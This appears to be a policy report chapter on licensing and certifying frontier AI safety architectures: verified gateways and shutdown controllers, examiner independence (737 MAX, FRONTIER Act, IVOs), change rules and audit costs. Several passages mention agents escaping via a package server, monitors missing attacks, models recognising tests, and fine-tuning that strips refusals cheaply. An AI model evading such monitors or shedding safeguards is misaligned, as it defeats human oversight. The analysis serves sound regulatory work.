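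ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million, mostly to teams that would use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Projects were due to start in September, but at the beginning of December the programme's funding page still carried a promise to name the successful teams in the coming months. The programme appears not to have published a verified security product yet, let alone a guaranteed safe AI system.

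### Proofs written by AI

AI models are becoming good at writing proofs, which is why ARIA changed direction and is also the best reason to expect more from proof. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checker accepts only valid steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded in 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Newer models can probably do better. But people had already written the specifications, and writing them is often the hard part for a real system.

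In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proof, to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Nearly every computer contains zlib. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Somebody still has to read the specification carefully, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything.

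When proofs are easy to produce, the examiner must therefore concentrate on the specification. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is funding tools to help people audit both. If a developer lets the same AI write the program, the specification and the proof, the checker will show only that the three agree. A person who understands the system would still have to check that the specification describes what the licence requires.

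### What a standard could require developers to prove

Requiring proof seems reasonable today for a part that is small, that people wrote in ordinary code, and whose job can be stated without mentioning harm. Several parts of the architecture described earlier meet these conditions. At seL4's rate of about 300 verified lines per person-year, verifying a 500-line gateway would take less than two person-years, even without help from AI.

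| Part | What the developer would prove | What would still need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | It forwards only listed commands and does not block them | Whether the listed commands are safe, and whether there is another route out |
| Permission checker | No agent gets access beyond what its current task allows | Whether the task needed that access |
| Log | No agent can change or remove an earlier entry | Whether every action reaches the log |
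| Shutdown controller | After a stop command, it starts no new work and ends all work on its list | Whether the list includes every running copy, and whether staff will give the command |
| Configuration check | A run starts only if the settings match the approved ones | Whether the approved settings were right |

The sandbox is harder to verify. seL4 shows that engineers can prove isolation between programs, but the software that runs frontier models in data centres is far larger, and proof effort has grown steeply with size. ARIA lists the software that runs AI models as a target for its new teams, which suggests that verifying it is still a research problem. A standard could require a verified kernel on the machine that hosts the gateway and accept attack tests for the rest of the sandbox until better tools exist.

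A standard should not require proof that a trained model used as a monitor will catch every attack, that a model will refuse dangerous requests, or that a whole system will not cause a catastrophe. Any such proof would rest on assumptions as hard to establish as its conclusion.

Where the standard requires proof, the applicant should submit the specification in both ordinary language and mathematics, a full list of assumptions, and evidence that the program running in the data centre is the one it verified. Attack tests would also have to continue. In ARIA's plan, teams build and verify for six weeks, a separate team attacks the result for a week, and everyone spends another week reviewing what happened. ARIA includes the attack because the specification may be incomplete, the team may have overlooked a kind of attack, or an assumption may fail in practice.

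In the 2026 breaches, a small gateway proved to pass on only requests for approved packages could have closed the route that OpenAI's agents found through the package server. It would not have prevented Anthropic's configuration error, and it could not block a second network connection that somebody had forgotten to close. ARIA excludes misconfiguration, tampering by suppliers and tricks played on staff from the threats its proofs are meant to prevent. It estimates that the attacks proofs could stop account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

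## Who examines the design, and when a change needs new approval

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to decide whether the developer proved the right thing and whether the rest of the evidence is good enough. A legislature could give that job to a government agency, a government-licensed private body, or some of the developer's own employees acting on the government's behalf. Those employees know the system best, but they have a conflict of interest because their employer wants it approved.

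### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates much of its work because aircraft manufacturers employ far more engineers than it does. At Boeing, selected employees review test results and approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The original design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight tests. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

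Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX as no worse than "hazardous", assuming that pilots would correct it within seconds. A "catastrophic" rating would have prevented the design from relying on one sensor, because the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

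The FAA's own staff also made mistakes. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the staff had not fully understood MCAS, partly because different groups had received only fragments of the information about it. An agency that delegates reviews still needs enough experts of its own to know which assumptions to question.

In December 2020 Congress tightened the system, in part by requiring the FAA to review the safety assumptions behind critical new features before it delegates decisions about them. An AI authority could similarly let the developer's employees review the code that formats an agent's answers, while its own staff examine the sandbox and the monitor. The developer's employees would need legal protection from dismissal. Even so, delegation looks riskier for frontier AI than for aircraft, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies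 that make them.

### The case for a government agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to do the examination. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to let the NSA examine a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to give the agency information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

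This is closer to a licence than most of the bills before Congress. But it has the same weakness as the proposed CAISI reviews, because the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The reviews would look for abilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a reviewer might never check whether the sandbox contains the system or whether the shutdown command reaches every copy.

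Security clearances are a good reason to involve the NSA in judging hacking and weapons risks, since it knows about threats that private testers do not. They matter much less for checking whether two barriers share a password. The NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so it might want to use the AI abilities it was examining. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying that the aim is to deploy AI safely and "win the race the right way", but an examiner with both aims may have to choose between them.

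### Developer tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private examiners. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

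| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
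| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment |

The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer could therefore pass the highest revenue threshold with an average of about $1.7 billion a year. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the under secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, but those are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold.

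The auditor checks each year whether a large developer followed its own framework. The under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Without them, the audit would have the same weakness as Ball's early certificates. The auditor must get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises without taking notes.

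The bill also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and, unlike under a licensing system, nobody has to judge whether the model is safe.

### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) has a harder job than the auditor. It must judge whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and precautions are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

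The bill defines "good enough" as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test includes probability, which the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, but it sets no maximum risk. A model expected to produce benefits worth $200 billion a year would pass even with a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion a year. By contrast, HSE's limit for accidents that kill at least 50 people is one in 5,000 a year, whatever the factory's profits. The bill's test also does not depend on who gets the benefits and who would suffer the disaster.

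An IVO would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information or a change to the model undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

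However, the IVO could not stop a release, and the bill does not directly require the developer to make the corrections. The under secretary's rules would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so they might require them. If they did not, a developer could reply on time that it intended to do nothing and face mainly bad publicity until the risk became imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, welcomed the bill but asked that the government be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

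To get a licence, a would-be IVO must submit its methods and the qualifications of its staff, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary must revoke the licence after finding, for example, that the IVO's methods have become obsolete or that models it verified fell short of the standard. In the second case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the failing and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. This gives it a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to recommend every correction it can think of, so that it has a defence whatever goes wrong.

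Licensed IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. ARI, by contrast, would make verifiers liable for negligence. Immunity might attract more firms to a new and risky business, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing their licence.

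OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo saw support for such audits from large developers and safety advocates. Amuse on X's opinion article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* accepts that small laboratories would not need an IVO, but warns that the system will work only if enough organisations qualify. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report on that market every year.

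### Who pays the examiner

A very large developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. An IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. Even if no developer offered a bribe, the IVO's managers would know that a client could move to a more lenient competitor.

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,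 and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the result does not show how much was due to payment alone. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI developer's precautions.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of the problem by barring the annual auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, it leaves the details to rules on conflicts of interest and funding. It does not specify how an organisation can be independent of the AI industry if that industry provides most of its funding.

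*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Anyone moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting the new job. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The paper also recommends work on other ways to pay auditors.

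The Gujarat arrangement seems the most promising. Developers would pay into a fund, and the authority would choose an IVO from the licensed list and pay it a fixed fee. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, so Congress could extend that fee to cover assessments. With only a few IVOs, the authority could not assign them entirely at random, because some would lack the right specialists or have a conflict of interest. But even if only two were suitable, the developer could not pick the more lenient one.

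### Powers over imminent catastrophic risk

If an IVO found that inadequate precautions posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decided there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the secretary or an officer designated by the secretary would also conduct the hearing.

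A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. A developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington, but until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The suspension of Fable was short enough that, under this bill, it could have begun and ended without court review.

However, the order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic complained that the June directive did not do this. The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still be able to use export controls if it gave another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

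The order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning or compressing the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, leaves companies to guess about derived models. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models. The breach would probably not have reached the bill's threshold for a catastrophe.

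### State laws and the November revision

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, California's transparency law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws the bill targets. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier June 2026 federal draft closely followed the state frontier laws in requiring developers to publish a safety framework and review it annually. The IVO is therefore probably the main new element of the FRONTIER Act for developers that already comply with those laws.

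Meanwhile, California legislators had introduced two bills on private examiners. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits, much as in Ball's scheme. AB 1405, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would let the public report misconduct.

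The federal ban might not apply to either idea. It covers obligations on developers, whereas AB 1405 put its duties on auditors and SB 813 let developers decide whether to take part. Developers could argue that the federal bill lists third-party auditing as a federal subject, so a court might have to decide.

Trahan has since changed her position and, in an outline of 19 November, proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported the proposal ten days later and said the full text was still unpublished. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

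If stricter state laws stayed in force, states could experiment, but somebody would have to decide what counts as stricter. For example, a state might require audits twice as often but allow the auditor to see much less.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires that AI systems for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, be examined before they are sold. In this conformity assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, among others. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, as toy manufacturers do.

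For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider's own staff do the assessment. No authority selects them or approves their work beforehand, although inspectors can check it later. In this respect, the EU gives AI companies more freedom than the FAA gave Boeing. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside examiner called a notified body. AI inside a product such as a medical device follows that product's procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

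European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one it accepts. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A biometrics provider that applies the relevant standards in full can also choose not to use a notified body. Without harmonised standards, providers have to work out for themselves what the Act's general language requires.

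The standards were late, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to delay the high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A legislature that wants to license safety architectures could avoid having to postpone its own rules by starting the compliance period only when the technical standard exists.

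The AI Act has separate rules for frontier models and does not require a conformity assessment for them as such. The coding agent would need an assessment only if its provider intended it for a high-risk use.

### Levels of assurance

Examinations also differ in how far the examiner relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly report on the properties of a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI generally.
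- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and looks across the company's systems, procedures and risks. Auditors do not yet have the methods or organisation to do this.
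- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company is deceiving her about anything significant. This is also not yet feasible.

An AAL-1 auditor might test the coding agent's monitor and accept the developer's word that customers get the same one. At AAL-2, she might also compare the test version with the company's configuration records and interview the engineers, but the company could still falsify the records. She would need AAL-4 to rule out a fraud like Volkswagen's, with the developer getting one model approved and running another. Nobody can yet check for deception that thoroughly, so a licence could not reliably guarantee that there was none.

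A higher level takes more work and money, but its conclusion does not stay valid for longer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it, and users change their behaviour. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically if a condition no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as management, review major changes when they happened, and use software to monitor the rest continuously.

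### Rules for changes in other fields

American nuclear law lets the operator decide, within limits, whether a change needs approval. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, an operator may alter a plant without a licence amendment unless the change affects the plant's technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. They cover changes that would

- increase the likelihood or consequences of a known accident or malfunction more than minimally;
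- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against the release of radioactive material;
- depart from the approved method of analysis.

The operator must record its reasoning and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The weakness is that the operator decides whether its own changes need prior approval. At San Onofre in California, the operator installed new steam generators largely under section 50.59. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in the operator's evaluation.

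Since 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for tumours in X-rays might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the updated software still finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a reserved set of images. The manufacturer can then release the update without another application.

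The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. As with the FDA's plans, a change that the provider planned for in the original assessment does not require a new one.

The FRONTIER Act defines "substantial modification" differently, as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is nearly circular, since the developer has to know whether it needs an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The under secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Even then, the developer would only have to publish a report by the time it deployed the change. The under secretary could, however, order a very large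 developer to undergo an extra assessment.

### Four changes to the coding agent

The table applies these rules to the coding agent by analogy, as if each one governed it.

| Change | Nuclear rule | FDA-style plan | EU definition | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, stronger weights | Approval, unless approved methods show that every limit still holds | No new approval if the plan covers the swap and the model passes its tests | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | A public report on the new model |
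| Access to email | Approval, because leaking email is a new type of accident | Probably new approval, because the agent has a new use | Probably a new assessment | A public report if the tool calls for a new risk assessment |
| A looser monitor setting | Approval if missed attacks increase more than minimally | No new approval within a range set in the plan | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | Unclear |
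| A customer's fine-tuning | No clear answer, because the rule addresses the licence holder | No new approval if the plan covers it | The customer may become responsible as the provider | A public report when the developer first offers fine-tuning |

New weights may not need a full examination every time. Nuclear plants have a practical solution to a similar problem. Operators replace part of the reactor's fuel every year and a half to two years, usually without a licence amendment, because they use methods the NRC has already approved to show that the new core stays within approved limits.

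An AI authority could likewise approve a set of tests and limits together with the architecture. Before each change of model, the developer would show that the new model was below the limit on dangerous capabilities and that the monitor still caught enough of a set of new attacks, including some devised by the new model. If the new model recognised tests more often, or revealed less in its written reasoning, the approved tests would no longer measure the same thing. The developer should then need approval for a new method, as a nuclear operator would.

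A new tool is easier to classify. A plan could pre-approve tools that only let the agent read more of what is already inside the sandbox. A tool that can send information out, spend money or change something outside the sandbox should need approval.

Loosening the monitor's setting is the change most likely to escape notice. Suppose customers complain about false alarms, and the developer makes the monitor flag slightly less. The share of attacks it misses rises by a tenth, from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and the developer calls this minimal. After ten such changes, the monitor misses about 2.6 per cent (1.1¹⁰). The rule should compare each new setting with the one the authority approved, not with the previous one. MCAS also shows the danger of later changes, since Boeing made the software much more powerful after its first safety analysis.

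Under the FRONTIER Act, loosening a setting might not count as a change in how the model is deployed. If the developer's framework specified the setting, the developer might have to publish a justification, but not until 30 days after the change.

Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a customer's needs, can remove safeguards even when it uses very little data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken the safeguards somewhat.

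The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of whether a model needs a new examination. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a normal customer would use.

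It would make more sense to approve the fine-tuning service once than to approve each fine-tuned version. The developer would have to show that the service screens customers' training data, automatically retests every fine-tuned version, and keeps the same monitor and sandbox around it. The safety case should assume that the model's refusals no longer work after fine-tuning. A customer who downloads the weights can bypass all these controls, so an authority could not approve the service for a model with public weights.

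The developer would usually be the first to decide whether any of the four changes needed approval. The configuration check proposed earlier could limit that discretion if it also accepted settings within a range the authority had allowed. If the developer considered any other change minor, it would have to enter the change and the reasons for that decision in the approved record before customers used the changed system. An examiner could then review a sample of these decisions.

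## What certification would cost in fees, staff and computing

Every examination, test and entry in the approved record takes staff time or computing time. A covered developer would face five kinds of direct cost.

| Item | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's fee | The examiner's staff, tools and overheads | The number and depth of examinations |
| Preparing the evidence | Tests, safety cases and staff to answer the examiner's questions | The number of models |
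| Engineering the architecture | Building barriers, monitors and shutdown controls that meet the standard | The complexity of the system |
| Running the safeguards | Computing for the monitors and staff to respond to alerts | The amount of use |
| Repeating the work | New tests, arguments and examinations after changes | The number of changes |

Only the cost of running the safeguards grows directly with use. A gateway costs the same to write whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, but a monitor that reads every command uses more computing with each one. Staffing is partly fixed. There are 168 hours in a week, so a developer needs four or five people to keep one on duty at all times, even if the monitor rarely raises an alert. Beyond that minimum, staffing depends on the number of alerts.

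The other four items do not depend on the number of customers, so they are the greatest burden for a developer with little revenue, even if the authority charges everyone the same fee.

### The price of an audit

Brundage and colleagues appear to have published the only estimates of what audits of frontier developers would cost at different depths. They put an AAL-1 audit at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, which nobody can yet carry out properly, might cost several million dollars a year. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to all of these figures.

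The AAL-2 figure looks low for the work involved. At $400 an hour, $1 million buys 2,500 hours, or ten people working full time for about six weeks. In that time they would have to interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the developer's tests and attack its safeguards. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they know the market, but they also have an interest in making audits look affordable.

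Audits would also take up the developer's staff time. The paper notes that deeper audits use more of the company's capacity as well as the auditor's, but it does not specify whether its prices include the company's share. According to the paper, automation and reusable tools are likely to make audits cheaper over time, but auditors may need more computing as the consequences of missing a problem become worse, which could cancel the saving.

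A certifier also has to recover its setup costs. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) explains that certifiers must invest heavily in methods, tools and training, and will do so only if they expect enough demand. If a certifier needed 50 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $20 million a year to run. With all five or so frontier developers as clients, it would have to charge each about $4 million a year. If two such certifiers shared the same five developers, the average fee would have to be $8 million. Competition between certifiers, which normally lowers prices, could therefore raise them in a market this small.

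### Where the European figures come from

People debating AI regulation often cite two other figures: that compliance costs a company up to €400,000, and that it adds 17 per cent to the cost of developing a system. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced the numbers behind both in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, written for the European Commission while it was preparing the AI Act.

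The 17 per cent is the cost of meeting the proposed law's requirements for an imaginary average system that cost €170,000 to develop. The study listed the tasks, estimated how long each would take and added them up:

- about 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, or €10,977;
- a fifth of a full-time employee, or €12,800;
- security testing, at €5,000;
- extra data, at €500.

The total is €29,277, or 17 per cent of €170,000, for a developer that was doing none of this already. The study then estimated how much existing practice would save by 2025, which reduced the average to €18,629, or 11 per cent.

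Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour too low for AI specialists. At €100 an hour, the same tasks would cost about €52,600, or 31 per cent of the cost of the system. The study calls the €29,277 an annual cost, but the figure includes tasks such as reading the new rules for the first time, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a second year.

These costs do not include an outside examination, which the study estimated at €23,000 for a single product. The company would spend €4,800 on paperwork and pay the examiner €18,200 for about 50 hours of work.

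The €400,000 figure is for a different situation, in which a company with 100 employees launches one medical device and has no quality management system (a documented set of procedures for developing and checking its products). The estimate comes mainly from interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. At the top of the range, setting up a quality management system, having it audited and getting the product reviewed would cost €330,050. An annual audit and one full-time employee to maintain the system would cost another €71,400, bringing the first-year total to €401,450. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered Cobbaert's estimates the most realistic.

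A company that already had a quality system would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 to upgrade it and certify the product. Smaller companies would pay less in total but more per employee, because the study treated about half of the set-up costs as fixed. The maximum for a company of 50 people was about €319,000, or €6,380 per employee, compared with about €4,000 per employee for the company of 100.

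### The dispute over the figures

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the figures famous in 2021. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he also claimed that a business with a turnover of €10 million could lose about 40 per cent of its profits by offering one high-risk product.

The Centre for European Policy Studies, which led the original research, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It argued that Mueller had probably applied the 17 per cent to all investment in AI, whereas the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which the study took to be a tenth of the total. It also argued that he had ignored what companies were already doing. Mueller put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025, while the study's highest estimate with both corrections was €726 million. Outside examinations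 would roughly double the €726 million.

CEPS was less convincing about the €400,000. It objected that Mueller had probably added together different numbers from its study, but the study itself includes that total, as a range of €264,400 to €401,450. Mueller's mistake was to apply the total to a small business, which Tech Monitor reported as having up to 50 employees or a turnover of €10 million, when the €401,450 was for a company of 100.

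They also disagreed about whether to count the cost of the quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff considered it misleading to include, because most companies that make AI systems already have one. That may be true of medical device manufacturers, but it was probably less true of young software companies. A single average cost hides this difference between companies.

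In November 2025 the Commission acknowledged that several costs could be higher than it had first estimated (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Its original impact assessment had put the maximum for a company at €10,000. The Commission also expected its proposed amendments to the AI Act to save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure their staff understood AI, and up to €204 million from applying the high-risk rules later. Neither change would reduce the cost of examining a safety architecture. Niestadt gives no new cost per system, so the figures from 2021 remain in use.

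Researchers often repeat the €400,000 and 17 per cent figures without the assumptions behind them. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite the €400,000 and then introduce the 17 per cent with the words "Put differently", but both figures could describe the same product only if it had cost about €2.4 million to develop. Marino and Lane (2026) also repeat both figures in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*.

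Neither figure can be scaled up to a frontier developer. If a model cost €1 billion to develop, 17 per cent of that would be €170 million, but the study's list of tasks would still come to €29,277, because the study counted hours and did not find that compliance costs rise with the price of the product. No evidence supports the first number, and the second, after paying for security testing and other items, would cover only a few weeks of one specialist's time. CEPS and Mueller disagreed about how much of the work a developer would do without the law, and that question also applies to frontier developers.

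### Prices from other fields

Longer-established approvals offer some real prices, though each could mislead.

NuScale, an American reactor company, announced in August 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work preparing the application to certify its small reactor, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now lists as the US600. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished its technical review in August 2020 and issued the certification rule in January 2023.

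If AI developers had to spend $500 million on certification, only the richest could apply. But much of NuScale's money paid for designing and testing the reactor, which it would have had to do anyway. A reactor developer can also spread the cost of a certificate over many plants, and over more years than an AI model stays in use. NuScale did not get that benefit. The first project to use its technology was cancelled in November 2023. By then, the company had raised the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts and applied for the new approval that this change required. The NRC granted it in May 2025, after a review that took less than two years and was faster than the first.

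The FDA's fees are far lower. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it charged $579,272 to review an application for premarket approval, the route for the riskiest medical devices. The usual fee was $26,067 for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Small businesses paid less. A manufacturer typically paid 15 per cent of the full fee, or about $87,000, to make a significant change to an approved high-risk device.

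These fees are a small fraction of what approval costs. In 2010 Josh Makower, a medical device entrepreneur, and two colleagues surveyed about 200 American companies with support from industry groups. The companies reported spending an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device from concept to approval, including $75 million on stages linked to the FDA, such as clinical trials. They had an interest in reporting high costs, and some would have run trials without the FDA. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the fee would be a minor expense. An AI authority could therefore charge a modest fee and still impose a very expensive process.

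Certifying aircraft software has no official price, but the current industry guidelines, from 2011, give a rough idea of the effort. They set 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D software. Someone independent of the developers must check 30 of the level A objectives and two of the level D objectives. But the number of objectives is a poor measure of cost, because one may require a short document and another many months of testing.

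Charles Fishman reported in Fast Company in 1996 that about 260 people maintained the Space Shuttle's 420,000 lines of flight software on a budget of $35 million a year. That was about $83 a line each year, or roughly twice as much in today's money. NASA was paying to change and check existing software, so the figure is most useful for estimating the cost of recurring work. It may still understate the cost for AI, since the Shuttle's engineers had exact specifications and nobody was trying to trick the software.

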